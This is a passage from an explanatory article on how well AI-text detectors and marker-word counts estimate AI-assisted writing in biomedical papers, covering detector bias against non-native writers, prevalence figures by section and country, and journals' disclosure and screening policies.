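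MixDetect is better at finding edits than at measuring their size. It separated edited from unedited words with an AUROC of 0.885, but its estimates of each substitution's size correlated only weakly with the true values (0.38). It also can't mark deleted words, because they are no longer in the text. If a model shortened "may reduce mortality in men" to "may reduce mortality", the claim would become broader, but MixDetect would have no new word to flag.

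Commercial detectors have moved in the same direction. Pangram's *Model card* (2026) for version 3.3 divides scores into human (up to 0.25), lightly AI-assisted (0.25 to 0.5), moderately AI-assisted (0.5 to 0.75) and AI (0.75 and above). A cut-off of 0.5 would therefore flag text that Pangram classes as moderately AI-assisted. Karr and colleagues used that cut-off with version 3.2. Pangram rescaled the scores between the two versions, so the bands may not fit their results exactly, but many of their flags could correctly identify abstracts that a person wrote and AI then rewrote.

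*Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 4 is better at recognising fine-grained edits. *Pangram 4 review* (Kharisma, 2026) gives the formula for Pangram's assistance score, the probability that the text is AI-generated plus half the probability that it is AI-assisted. A score of 0.5 can therefore mean either that the detector is certain a model edited the text or that it is split evenly between fully human and fully generated, so readers need to interpret the score together with the label.

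Kharisma reports that Pangram 4 labelled only 0.01% of student texts polished with Grammarly, Apple Intelligence or Gemini as fully AI-generated, down from 0.18% for version 3. A rate this low protects students who had help with their language. It does not mean that the detector recognised the help, because labelling a polished text as fully human also keeps the rate low.

Lucky Atamhenwan ran 81 essays with varying amounts of AI text through Turnitin, another detector, which many universities use. The results suggest that such tools overstate minor AI use and understate heavy use, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026). Any uncertain estimate that minimises its average error tends to fall towards the middle in this way.

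Labels for partial AI use also produce more false alarms. Pangram's *Introducing AI Assistance Detection* reports that version 3.0 labelled 0.14% of essays that people wrote unaided as lightly assisted, 0.013% as moderately assisted and 0.0064% as fully AI-generated. A school that acted on any of these labels would wrongly accuse about 25 times as many students as one that acted only on "fully AI-generated". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) describes the same pattern in essays from before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero rarely labelled these essays "AI", but the false positive rate rose sharply when "mixed" labels were counted too.

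### False accusations of non-native English writers

In 2023 Weixin Liang, James Zou and colleagues at Stanford tested seven widely used detectors on essays that Chinese students had written for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language (Najarro, 2023, *Another AI Issue for Schools to Know About*). The detectors flagged more than 60% of the essays as AI-written.

Emi (2025) argues in *How accurate is Pangram AI Detection on ESL?* that detectors that rely on how predictable a text is can mistake writing by people with a smaller English vocabulary for a machine's. These writers tend to choose common words, which makes their text more predictable.

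Emi, a co-founder of Pangram Labs, also notes that the Stanford test had only 91 TOEFL essays and counted some text as human even though GPT-4 had modified it. The second criticism is about how to classify edited text, and it does not explain the high false positive rate on the unedited essays.

Detectors have improved a great deal since then:

| Human texts by non-native writers | Detector | Texts | Wrongly flagged |
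|---|---|---|---|
| The same TOEFL essays | GPTZero | 91 | 1.1% |
| The same TOEFL essays | Pangram | 91 | 0% |
| Three other collections of learners' English | Pangram | 24,930 | 0.03% |
| Abstracts in Pratama's study | GPTZero | 36 | 0% |
| Student papers in a Brussels study | Pangram | 40 | 0% |

The figures for the TOEFL essays and the other learners' texts come from the detectors' makers. The results in the last two rows are more independent, but their samples are very small, and each result is compatible with a true rate of several percent. Kharisma, who reports the Brussels result, uses Pangram to check a company blog.

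The version of Pangram that Emi tested was probably still somewhat biased against non-native English writers, although Emi writes that its false positive rate on their texts is not significantly higher than its general rate of 0.01%. At that general rate, the 25,021 texts in the test would produce two or three false positives, but there were eight. Chance would produce eight or more in fewer than one in 200 such tests. The false positives affected about one writer in 3,000, and the company later said that version 3.3 reduced them.

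More varied training data is a likely reason for the improvement. Emi describes a 2024 study by ETS, which runs the GRE admissions test, that used about 2,000 samples of non-native writing. The researchers found no bias in simple detectors they had trained themselves, and Emi infers that enough non-native writing in the training data removes most of the bias.

Not every detector has improved. *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, from the British higher education think tank HEPI, argues that false positive rates still vary widely between tools and are highest for students who learned English later. The DetectGPT website is one tool to avoid, as it wrongly flagged 36% of non-native authors' abstracts in Pratama's study. Most of the newer tests use learners' essays, which may differ in vocabulary and structure from a researcher's unedited manuscript.

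### Language help that a journal permits

Flagging an author who had no help from a model is an error, but if a model improved the author's English, the flag may correctly describe the wording and still do harm if the editor takes it as a sign of misconduct. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, accepts helpful automation as long as people remain responsible for the work, according to Western University's *Scholarly publishers, authors, and the use of AI*.

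A detector with no bias can still flag one group of authors more often than another. In an invented example, a journal allows polishing and receives manuscripts from 1,000 native and 1,000 non-native authors, all of whom follow the rules. The detector flags 0.1% of unaided manuscripts and 64% of polished ones, whoever wrote them.

| Authors | Polished with a model | Flagged after polishing | Flagged without any AI help |
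|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 native | 200 | 128 | about 1 |
| 1,000 non-native | 600 | 384 | fewer than 1 |

Non-native authors receive three times as many flags as native authors, and almost none of these flags are technically false positives. Better accuracy on unaided writing would therefore barely change the totals. The journal could reduce the totals by raising its threshold or ignoring labels for partial assistance, but it would then miss more of the heavy rewriting that adds claims the authors never made.

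Emi acknowledges that non-native students are more likely to use tools such as ChatGPT to improve their writing, and that enough of this editing will trigger a detector. Authors who disguise AI text can often avoid detection, so detectors may disproportionately flag people who used a model openly and within the rules.

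## How much of the biomedical literature is written with AI help?

By the end of 2025, most new biomedical papers probably contained some AI-assisted writing. The highest estimate is 89% of the open-access papers that appeared in PubMed Central in December 2025. Detectors find AI-generated passages in a much smaller share of papers, probably in large part because many authors use a model only for light editing.

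The 89% figure comes from counting words across more than a million papers, which doesn't require deciding whether a model helped with any particular one.

### Excess words and the 13.5% lower bound

Researchers estimated the death toll of the COVID-19 pandemic by comparing the number of deaths with the number expected from earlier years, so they did not need to determine the cause of each death. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to the words in 15.1 million PubMed abstracts from 2010 to 2024.

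For each word, they found the share of each year's abstracts that contained it. They predicted the 2024 share by adding twice the rise from 2021 to 2022 to the 2022 share. If a word had become less common, they used the 2022 share unchanged, which makes the excess over the prediction a cautious estimate. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than predicted, and the share containing "delves" was 28 times the predicted share.

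Some words come into fashion every year, so Kobak and colleagues repeated the calculation for earlier years. In 2021, during the pandemic, they found 190 words with a large excess, nearly all of them about the subject matter, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir". In 2024 they found 454, of which 379 were style words such as "crucial" and "showcasing". A new disease can explain the excess of subject words in 2021, but it is hard to see what besides chatbots would explain the excess of style words in 2024.

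These 379 style words are the marker words. If models caused the excess of "potential", they were used on at least 5.2% of abstracts. Kobak and colleagues raised this lower bound by counting the abstracts that contained at least one word from a set of marker words. The excess was 13.6 percentage points for a set of 291 rare words and 13.4 points for a separate set of ten common ones, including "across", "crucial" and "insights". They averaged the two to get a lower bound of 13.5% for 2024, which amounts to at least 200,000 papers a year.

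The true share had to be higher, because some AI-edited abstracts contain none of the marker words and others contain only ones the authors would have used anyway.

### From the excess to a share of papers

Lena Holzwarth, Rita González-Márquez and Dmitry Kobak dealt with both problems in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, which they posted in August 2026. Their method starts from four quantities:

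- q is the share of abstracts that contain a marker word now.
- p_human is the share that would contain it if nobody used a language model.
- p_LLM is the share of AI-assisted abstracts that contain it.
- β is the share of all abstracts that are AI-assisted, which is what they want to know.

The abstracts with the word are a mixture of unaided and AI-assisted ones, so

q = (1 − β) p_human + β p_LLM

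Solving for β gives

β = (q − p_human) / (p_LLM − p_human)

Researchers can count q directly. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated p_human by fitting a straight line to the word's frequency from 2018 to 2022 and extending it. They had no way to observe p_LLM, but a share cannot exceed 1. Replacing p_LLM with 1 makes the denominator as large as possible, and therefore the result as small as possible:

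β ≥ (q − p_human) / (1 − p_human)

In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of the abstracts in PubMed Central, while the trend predicted 33%. The lower bound is

(0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.17 / 0.67 ≈ 0.25

At least 25% of the abstracts were therefore AI-assisted, if the trend is right. The simple excess is only 17 points because a third of the AI-assisted abstracts would have contained "these" without AI help. The bound also assumes that every AI-assisted abstract contains "these". If only 70% do, the true share would be 0.17 / (0.70 − 0.33), or 46%.

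Other researchers measure p_LLM by having models produce scientific text and counting the words in it. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of mixture model to 1.12 million papers from January 2020 to September 2024. The estimate depends on the models and prompts used. For the word "these", a p_LLM of 0.90 instead of 0.70 would lower the estimate from 46% to 30%. Holzwarth and colleagues point out that two studies of this type put AI use in computer-science abstracts from early 2024 at 18% and 35%.

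### Why a set of words gives a better estimate

Holzwarth and colleagues avoid having to choose prompts by using sets of marker words large enough that almost every AI-assisted text should contain at least one. The true p_LLM is then close to 1, so the lower bound is close to the true share of AI-assisted texts.

The table shows how this works when the true share is 60% (the other numbers are invented too).

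| Set of marker words | p_human | p_LLM | q | Simple excess | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 12% | 13% |
| Medium | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 30% | 50% |
| Large | 0.80 | 0.995 | 0.917 | 12% | 59% |
| Very large | 0.995 | 0.9999 | 0.9979 | 0.3% | 59% |

The simple excess never rises above 30%, whereas the lower bound nearly reaches the true share of 60%. But the very large set is useless in practice, because an error of 0.002 in the prediction of 0.995 moves the bound to 31% or 71%, depending on the direction. The same error barely changes the bound from the large set.

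Holzwarth and colleagues tried 19 frequency limits for the set of marker words, starting with only the rarest and adding more common ones. They discarded any set with a standard error above 2.5 percentage points or a p_human of at least 0.999, and took the highest remaining bound as their estimate of β. In simulations with 100,000 documents and 500 marker words, the estimate was always within two percentage points of the true share.

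The simulation confirms the arithmetic, but it took the human word frequencies from simulated texts with no AI assistance, so it did not test how well past trends predict those frequencies. It also gave every AI-assisted document the same raised chance of containing each word. In practice, the amount of assistance varies, and a text in which a model corrected only two verbs may contain no marker words.

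### Results by section and country

The analysis covered 1,194,287 English-language papers from 2017 to 2025, all with an introduction, methods, results and discussion. These are the estimated shares with AI-assisted writing:

| Part of the paper | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 | December 2025, 255-word samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% | 67% |
| Introduction | 11% | 34% | 50% | 63% | 59% |
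| Methods | 11% | 29% | 46% | 54% | 32% |
| Results | 11% | 30% | 47% | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 14% | 43% | 68% | 78% | 68% |
| Full paper | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% | 40% |

Whole sections are hard to compare because longer ones give writers more chances to use a model. The median Results section has 1,852 words, while the median abstract has 248. Holzwarth and colleagues also took one random 255-word passage from each section. Discussion passages were about twice as likely as Methods passages to show AI assistance.

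In the last row of the table, an estimated 89% of papers had AI help somewhere, but a random 255-word stretch of a paper had only a 40% chance of showing it. Neither number measures how much of the wording came from a model.

The estimate for 2024 abstracts, 31%, is more than twice the earlier lower bound of 13.5%. The earlier figure covered all of PubMed and the later one only open-access papers, but most of the increase probably comes from the change in method. Kobak at first suspected a calculation error and accepted the new figures only after repeated checks, according to a news report by 王 (2026), *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象* ("90% of biomedical papers show signs of AI assistance").

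The share of papers written with AI help differs widely between countries. For full papers in 2025, the estimates were 85% for South Korea, 82% for China, 80% for Taiwan, 39% for the United States and 28% for the United Kingdom. The combined estimate was 37% for countries where most people speak English natively and 72% for all others.

The estimates for English-speaking countries are the least certain. In 2022, 92% of their papers already contained at least one word from the set that Holzwarth and colleagues used for this comparison, so models could raise the share by only 8 percentage points. The standard error is 7 points for the United Kingdom and 11 for Australia. Kobak and colleagues suggest another reason for caution, that native speakers may use models just as often but be better at noticing and deleting unnatural-sounding words.

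### Could human vocabulary have changed?

All of these estimates depend on p_human, which nobody has been able to observe since chatbots became common. People who read a lot of AI-written text may start to use its marker words themselves. Those words would then become more frequent even in papers written without AI, and the method would count those papers as AI-assisted.

The estimate is quite sensitive to how much of the marker vocabulary people have picked up in their own writing. In the set for the country comparison, the share of full papers with at least one marker word rose from 83% in 2022 to 95% in 2025, which led to an overall estimate that 68% of papers were written with AI help. That estimate implies that about 84% of papers would have contained a marker word without AI help. If people had picked up enough of the vocabulary to raise that share to 90%, the estimate would fall to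 50%.

Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge the problem and cite evidence that chatbots have already influenced spoken English. But they argue that people change their vocabulary more slowly than a model changes a draft, and that some authors now avoid the best-known marker words, which lowers the estimate. They also cite surveys, including one by the publisher Wiley in mid-2025 in which more than 70% of respondents used a language model for help with writing.

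Older surveys agree less well with the estimates. In a *Nature* survey of 5,229 researchers in spring 2024, 28% had used a model to edit a paper, while the estimate for full papers that year was 52%. However, most biomedical papers have several authors, and only one of them needs to use a model. If two people work on the text and each has an independent 28% chance of using one, the chance that at least one does is 48%.

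Disclosures are a poorer check, because few authors make them. Authors disclosed AI help with the writing in only 0.2% of the *JAMA Network Open* articles that Wolfrath and colleagues examined. Disclosure may be more common in preprints. Abrishami reports in *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools* that 17% of biology preprints include a statement acknowledging the use of a language model, though such a statement can also refer to help with code or analysis.

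The words that models favor also change. Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, counted 68 marker words and phrases in 221,425 abstracts of funded research grants. They became more common after ChatGPT's release at all three agencies studied. By 2026 their frequency had fallen well below its peak at the US National Science Foundation and UK Research and Innovation, but it was still rising at the US National Institutes of Health, which funds biomedicine. Naser can't tell whether researchers at the first two agencies used models less, switched to newer models or deleted the marker words. Estimates of AI use based on a 2024 list of marker words may therefore be increasingly too low.

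### Longer papers contain more words of every kind

Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, found a further weakness in the full-paper estimates when they tried the method on astronomy. They replaced the marker words with ten neutral ones, such as "galaxy" and "observed", whose frequency should not depend on AI use. The estimate should have been close to zero, but it was 51%, slightly more than the 47% they got from the marker words.

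Saad and Ting blame the length of the papers. The median astronomy paper grew from about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025, and a longer paper is more likely to contain any given word at least once. Their own method measures how often marker words occur for a given length of text, and compares this rate with the rates in papers from before 2020 and in 392 papers whose authors disclosed using a model. They estimate that 54% of astronomy papers in 2025 were AI-assisted if the marker words' earlier upward trend continued in human writing, and about 80% if it stopped in 2020.

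The failure on neutral words may be less serious in the biomedical data. If papers are getting longer at a steady rate, the trend line from 2018 to 2022 already allows for that. Words like "observed" also presumably appear in almost every astronomy paper, and small errors have large effects when words are that common. Holzwarth and colleagues discard their least stable sets. But they report no test with neutral words, so the full-paper figures of 77% and 89% could be too high.

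Longer papers cannot inflate estimates from the 255-word samples, because the samples have a fixed length. In December 2025, 68% of the samples from Discussion sections showed AI assistance, so at least 68% of papers had some AI help that month. The same reasoning gives at least 57% for the whole of 2025. Both figures still assume that human vocabulary followed its earlier trend.

### Three detectors on 15,553 oncology abstracts

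Researchers can also estimate prevalence by running a detector on many papers and counting how many it flags. The equation for marker words still applies, but q is now the share of papers flagged, p_human is the detector's false positive rate and p_LLM is its true positive rate.

In *Characterizing the Increase in Artificial Intelligence Content Detection in Oncology Scientific Abstracts*, Howard, Li and colleagues (2024) ran three commercial detectors, GPTZero, Originality.ai and Sapling, on 15,553 abstracts from the 2021 to 2023 annual meetings of the American Society of Clinical Oncology. They set the thresholds using 100 human abstracts from 2018 and 2019 and 200 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written from the same titles. Each detector caught at least 96% of the AI abstracts and flagged at most one of the human ones.

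On the real meeting abstracts, the detectors largely disagreed. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.47 for Sapling and GPTZero but only 0.14 for Sapling and Originality.ai. Low correlations are less damning than they look, because most of the abstracts were probably human-written, and detectors have no reason to rank human texts in the same order. The numbers of flags are more of a concern:

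| Detector | Flagged in 2021 | Flagged in 2023 | AI-generated abstracts in 2023, by the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality.ai | 177 of 4,595 (3.9%) | 386 of 5,760 (6.7%) | 3.1% |
| Sapling | 21 of 4,595 (0.5%) | 62 of 5,760 (1.1%) | 0.6% |

The estimates in the last column assume that the flags from 2021 were false positives, since ChatGPT did not yet exist, and use the true positive rates from the test abstracts (96% and 97%). One detector's estimate is about five times the other's. Both show an increase, but Howard and colleagues overstate its size by reporting that the number of flags increased by 218% and 295%. The counts rose to those percentages of their earlier levels, so the increases were 118% and 195%.

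The detectors also gave conflicting results about which authors were using AI. The odds of Originality.ai flagging an abstract were 2.7 times as high for abstracts from East Asia and the Pacific as for those from North America, while the other two detectors flagged both regions at similar rates. After Howard and colleagues used Google Translate to translate the human abstracts into Spanish and back, Originality.ai flagged a third of them and GPTZero flagged none.

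All three detectors had trouble with abstracts that were only partly AI-generated. Howard and colleagues gave human-written abstracts an AI-written Background section and chose new thresholds for this task. Originality.ai caught 47.5% of the mixed abstracts but flagged 11% of the fully human ones, while GPTZero caught 15.5% and flagged 1%.

Estimating prevalence from a count of flags requires knowing what kind of AI assistance authors used. If most AI-assisted abstracts in 2023 were of this mixed kind, and Originality.ai's true positive rate for them was 20% instead of 96%, the same flags would imply that 18% of abstracts were AI-assisted, not 3%.

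### Why 77% and 12.4% can both be right for 2025

Richard She found at least one AI-written passage in 12.4% of biomedical papers from 2025. The marker-word estimate for that year is 77%, but it measures something different.

The 77% includes any paper in which a model left a trace in the wording, even if it only polished one paragraph. The 12.4% includes only papers in which Pangram classified a window of several hundred words as AI-generated. A researcher who had a chatbot polish a few sentences in each section could easily add "crucial" and "notably" to a paper without Pangram classifying any window as AI-generated.

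Marker words cannot distinguish text that a model generated from text that it merely corrected. Andrew Gray of University College London says the same of detectors in the report by 王. His claim is too broad for the newest detectors, which estimate the degree of editing, but Richard She's count is based only on whether each paper contains a flagged passage.

The studies also sampled different journals. Richard She's 13 journals include several very selective ones, whereas PubMed Central covers thousands of journals, and *Scientific Reports* contributed the most papers to the marker-word study. In Kobak and colleagues' 2024 data, the lower bound was 7% for *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* together, 10% for the more specialised Nature journals, and 21% for journals from the open-access publisher MDPI.

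The rate in the selective journals was between half and three-quarters of the 13.5% average. If that still held in 2025, roughly 40% to 57% of papers in such journals would have been AI-assisted, and Pangram would have flagged between a fifth and a third of them. The choice of journals therefore explains part of the gap, but most of it remains.

Comparing the same countries leads to a similar conclusion:

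| Country | AI-assisted, from marker words | At least one AI passage, from Pangram | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 85% | 32% | 2.7 |
| China | 82% | 26% | 3.2 |
| United States | 39% | 7.4% | 5.3 |

Both methods rank the countries in the same order, which is some evidence that they detect the same behaviour. The ratio could be larger for the United States because American authors mostly use models for small changes, but the country's marker-word estimate is also rather uncertain. One study assigns papers to countries by the first author's institution and the other by the senior author's.

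The difference in which sections were analyzed explains little. Richard She left out Methods, but that section shows fewer traces of AI writing than any other, and the marker-word estimate for Discussion sections alone is already 68% for 2025.

### The puzzle of 2024

The figures for 2024 are much harder to reconcile. The marker-word estimate is that 52% of 2024 papers had AI help, but Richard She found hardly any AI passages in papers from 2022 to 2024, then a sudden jump in 2025. If Pangram had flagged the same proportion of AI-assisted papers in 2024 as in 2025, it should have found AI passages in about 8% of the 2024 papers.

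Publication delays could explain some of this, since selective journals often take a year or more to publish a paper. If AI use in the 13 journals ran a full year behind the rest of the literature, the 12.4% for 2025 would correspond to a marker-word estimate of 52%, and the 2024 figure to an estimate of 19%. At the 2025 ratio of 12.4 to 52, Pangram should still have flagged 4.5% of the 2024 papers.

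Authors may also have changed how they used the models. If they mostly used them to correct grammar in 2024 and began to generate whole paragraphs in 2025, marker words would increase gradually, but flagged passages would increase suddenly. This is plausible, but nobody has measured whether authors' use changed in this way.

Another possibility is that Pangram missed text from older models. Researchers who published in 2024 would have used the chatbots of 2023 and early 2024, but Richard She measured Pangram's catch rate only on text from 2025 models. Testing it on sections written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would show whether it catches them less often. Wolfrath and colleagues ran Originality.ai on articles in *JAMA Network Open* and found that the share flagged generally rose, from 0% in January 2022 to 11.3% in March 2025. The sudden jump may therefore be specific to Pangram or to the 13 journals.

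The marker-word estimate for 2024 could be too high, for instance because papers grew longer, but the true figure is unlikely to be near zero. Richard She's 13 journals include *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and even the cautious 2025 method gave an estimate of at least 7% for the share of 2024 abstracts in those three journals written with AI assistance.

Researchers could next run both methods on the same papers, by counting the marker words in the 2024 papers that Pangram classified as human-written. If these words are much more common than the trend in the same journals predicts, and neutral words of similar frequency are not, the detector probably missed a lot of AI editing. If the marker words are no more common than predicted, the 52% does not apply to these journals.

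## What can journals do with a detector's result?

A flag from a good detector gives an editor a reason to ask the authors how they used AI. It seldom proves that they broke a rule, because the main medical publishers allow some AI help and a detector analyzes only the submitted text, not what the authors wrote before a model changed it. Detectors are more useful for following trends across a journal's submissions. An editor deciding whether to trust a single paper usually learns more from checking its content, starting with whether its references exist.

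### How many flags would be correct?

Suppose a journal screens 10,000 abstracts. A model generated 1,000 of them, and the detector catches 85% of those, or 850. People wrote the other 9,000 without any help, and the detector's false positive rate determines how many of them it wrongly flags:

| False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
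| 5% | 850 | 450 | 65% |
| 0.1% | 850 | 9 | 99% |

A third of the authors flagged by the first detector wrote every word themselves. Some older detectors had similar error rates on medical abstracts, while the best current ones probably have rates close to those in the second row. Both detectors miss 150 generated abstracts, so the lack of a flag doesn't show that a person wrote the text.

The share of correct flags also depends on how common AI text is among the submissions. If π is the share of abstracts that a model generated, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

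πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

At a journal where models generated only 100 of the 10,000 abstracts, the share falls to 15% for the first detector and 90% for the second. An editor therefore can't interpret a flag using the detector's error rates alone.

The example so far leaves out edited text, which is probably more common than generated text. Suppose that 5,000 of the 9,000 human authors had a model polish their abstracts, and that the better detector flags a tenth of those. It now produces 1,354 flags:

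- 850 on generated abstracts
- 500 on polished ones
- 4 on abstracts that people wrote unaided

Nearly all of these flags correctly identify a model's wording, but more than a third are on abstracts that people wrote themselves and then polished with a model. Those authors did nothing wrong if the journal allows polishing. The 850 who submitted generated abstracts may also have followed the rules, if the journal accepts generated text and they disclosed it.

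### Screening at the cancer journals

The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) has tried a detector on real submissions. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale analysed abstracts, Methods sections and reviewers' comments that ten AACR journals received from 2021 to 2024. The detector was Pangram, according to Price's *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (2025), which quotes a news report in *Nature*.

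| Text | Flagged, January 2021 to September 2022 | Flagged in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 40 of 18,467 (0.22%) | 2,749 of 11,959 (23%) |
| Methods sections | 13 of 18,303 (0.07%) | 1,209 of 11,875 (10%) |
| Reviewers' comments | 4 of 12,908 (0.03%) | 348 of 7,211 (4.8%) |

The flagged texts in the middle column predate ChatGPT, so the flags were almost certainly false alarms. The false-alarm rate for abstracts is about ten times what Nakajima and Mizuno found for Pangram on published *PNAS* abstracts. Manuscripts that haven't been copyedited may be harder for the detector, or the two teams may have used different versions and thresholds. Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.22%, only about 26 of the 2,749 flags from 2024 would be false. Counting only scores of 0.9 or higher would have reduced the early false alarms from 40 to 7 for abstracts, and to zero for the other two kinds of text.

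Even a correct flag is hard to interpret, because Evanko and Di Natale could not distinguish generated text from translated or edited text, and AACR's rules depend on that distinction. AACR's journal policy, as quoted in Enago's *American Association for Cancer Research AI Guidelines*, treats revising or translating the authors' own text as a limited case and requires a detailed description whenever AI produces new text. For meeting abstracts, AACR (2025) tells authors to disclose AI-produced text in a sentence at the end.

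Fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their AI use, even though AACR required it, according to the *Nature* report that Price quotes. Evanko and Di Natale give no disclosure rate in their own summary. The 25% presumably refers to authors whose text Pangram flagged. If it referred to all authors, about as many would have disclosed AI use as were flagged, which would suggest that most authors who used AI complied.

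Authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to have AI text in their manuscripts, so any penalty for a flag would fall mainly on people writing in a second language. Before peer review, editors also rejected manuscripts with AI text substantially more often, wherever the authors worked. People who write weaker papers may rely more on chatbots, or editors may react badly to the style, but the study can't separate these explanations.

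In late 2023 the journals banned reviewers from using generative AI, but the ban had only a brief effect. Flagged comments fell from 46 to 34 in the last quarter of that year and then began to rise again. Evanko and Di Natale describe this as a drop of more than 50%, but their counts give 26%.

### What journals require in 2026

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, ICMJE (2026), added a section on AI to its recommendations in January. Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, journals should ask authors at submission whether they used AI, and authors who did should describe how in the cover letter and in the paper. Nondisclosure may require a correction and may count as misconduct "in some circumstances". ICMJE's *Editors' Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* recommends that editors ask authors about AI use, but warns that some will not disclose it even when asked.

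Large publishers have more detailed rules. Elsevier last updated its *Generative AI policies for journals* in June 2026. The JAMA Network released new guidance in August, according to NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026). The details of the JAMA rules below come from RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026), a summary whose author disclosed using AI to research and organise it.

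| Use of AI | ICMJE | Elsevier | JAMA Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar checks | Generally acceptable | No declaration needed | No disclosure needed |
| Translation or substantial rewriting | Disclose | Declare, and check the result | Disclose, and check the result |
| Generating text | Depends on the context; disclose | Unacceptable for whole sections without a real intellectual contribution from the authors; declare other uses | Banned for opinion pieces, letters and online comments; disclose other uses |
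| Reviewers | Follow the journal's policy or ask permission; disclose | No uploading of manuscripts; may use private tools to improve a report's language; disclose | No entering of manuscripts into outside AI tools |

Most of these rules depend on facts that a detector cannot establish. Elsevier requires authors to disclose AI use that makes substantive changes to sentence structure, but not use that only corrects grammar. A detector that estimates the degree of editing might help with clear cases, but its score can't show whether the authors made a real intellectual contribution. For more direct evidence, Elsevier advises authors to save their prompts, the model's output and drafts with tracked changes, and expects them to provide documentation if an editor asks.

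Confidentiality rules also limit screening. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* bars editors, reviewers and publishers from uploading a manuscript to an AI system that can't guarantee confidentiality, unless the authors give explicit permission. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Reviewers* repeats the warning for reviewers. Many detectors are AI systems that run on another company's servers, so an editor who pastes an unpublished abstract into a free one may break these rules. A journal that wants to screen submissions needs a confidentiality agreement with the detector's maker, a detector it can run itself, or the authors' consent.

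### Few authors disclose

BMJ Group has required authors to disclose AI use since April 2024. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues) examined 25,114 research manuscripts that 49 BMJ Group journals received between April and November 2024. Only 1,431 (5.7%) disclosed any use of AI. In 87% of those, the authors had used it to improve their writing.

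The marker-word estimate for full biomedical papers in 2024 was 52%, roughly nine times as high. The two figures cover different journals, and some authors probably did not count a grammar check as AI use. But such a large gap is hard to explain unless many authors used a model without disclosing it.

AlFayyad and colleagues also report that disclosure ranged from 31% of submissions in Europe to 1% in Oceania. But these figures must be each region's share of all disclosures, because Europe supplied a quarter of the manuscripts and a 31% rate there would put the overall rate above 5.7%. The actual rates are about 7% for Europe and 2% for Oceania.

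According to RheumNow, some authors don't disclose their use of AI because they fear that editors will judge the paper more harshly, and others are unfamiliar with the requirement. The fear is understandable because the cancer journals rejected manuscripts with AI text at a higher rate, even though the AI text may not have caused the rejections.

### Ban, disclose, screen or monitor?

One argument for a complete ban on AI-written text is that future language models may get worse if they train on papers other models wrote. A ban would also be simple to state, but journals would have to enforce it, including by retracting papers when AI text comes to light after publication. An estimated 89% of open-access biomedical papers from late 2025 show signs of AI help, so a complete ban would make most authors rule-breakers and take language help away from those who need it most.

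Narrow bans are easier to defend. Readers want an opinion piece to contain its author's own views. The JAMA Network adopted its ban after editors noticed a surge in opinion pieces and letters, often from people without expertise in the topic. The ban will still be hard to enforce because letters are short and give a detector little evidence.

Mandatory disclosure lets authors use a model openly and lets readers take that into account. It requires almost nothing of the journal, but few authors comply. One critic calls the arrangement untenable because of the stigma attached to AI use. Authors who disclose bear that stigma, while those who don't rarely face any consequence. Journals could reduce the stigma by assuming that authors used AI and asking what they used it for, with separate boxes for grammar, translation, rewriting and new text. *Recommendations on the Use of AI in Scholarly Communication*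 (2024), from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), urges journals to monitor whether authors follow their AI policy and to publish regular reports, which would help show how well the policy works.

Routine screening treats every author alike and gives editors a result to compare with authors' disclosure statements. The low false positive rates at the cancer journals make it more practical than it was in 2023. However, authors who know that a journal uses a detector can rewrite their text until it passes, and text from a new model may escape detection until the detector's maker updates it. There also seems to be no agreed response to a flagged paper. Rejecting it could punish authors for language help that the journal permits. Making them reword it would lower the detector's score without making the findings more reliable.

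If a journal screens submissions, the editor's most defensible response to a flag is to ask the authors how they used a model and whether they have earlier drafts. Drafts can quickly clear an author who only had a model polish the text. Missing drafts prove little, since many people overwrite their files.

A journal can also run a detector or count marker words across all its submissions without acting on any individual result. Nobody faces an accusation, and the journal can subtract the expected false positives from the total. This is how the cancer journals learned that their ban on reviewers using AI had stopped working, which they could not have found out by asking the reviewers. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* describes such estimates as crucial for shaping guidelines.

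Monitoring doesn't stop bad papers, and the trend can mislead if authors change models. Suppose the share of abstracts containing AI text stays at 30%, but the detector's true positive rate falls from 90% to 60% when a new chatbot becomes popular. The share flagged would fall from 27% to 18%, and the journal may wrongly credit its policy with reducing AI use. To avoid this, it would have to retest the detector on text from each major new model.

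Disclosure combined with monitoring seems the best choice for most journals on current evidence. Screening individual papers as well is useful only if editors have time to follow up on the papers flagged.

### Checking references instead of authorship

A paper can be sound or fraudulent whether a model or a person wrote it, so an editor who wants to protect readers can look for errors directly. Invented references are a good place to start, because an editor can check whether a cited paper exists without knowing who wrote the citation.

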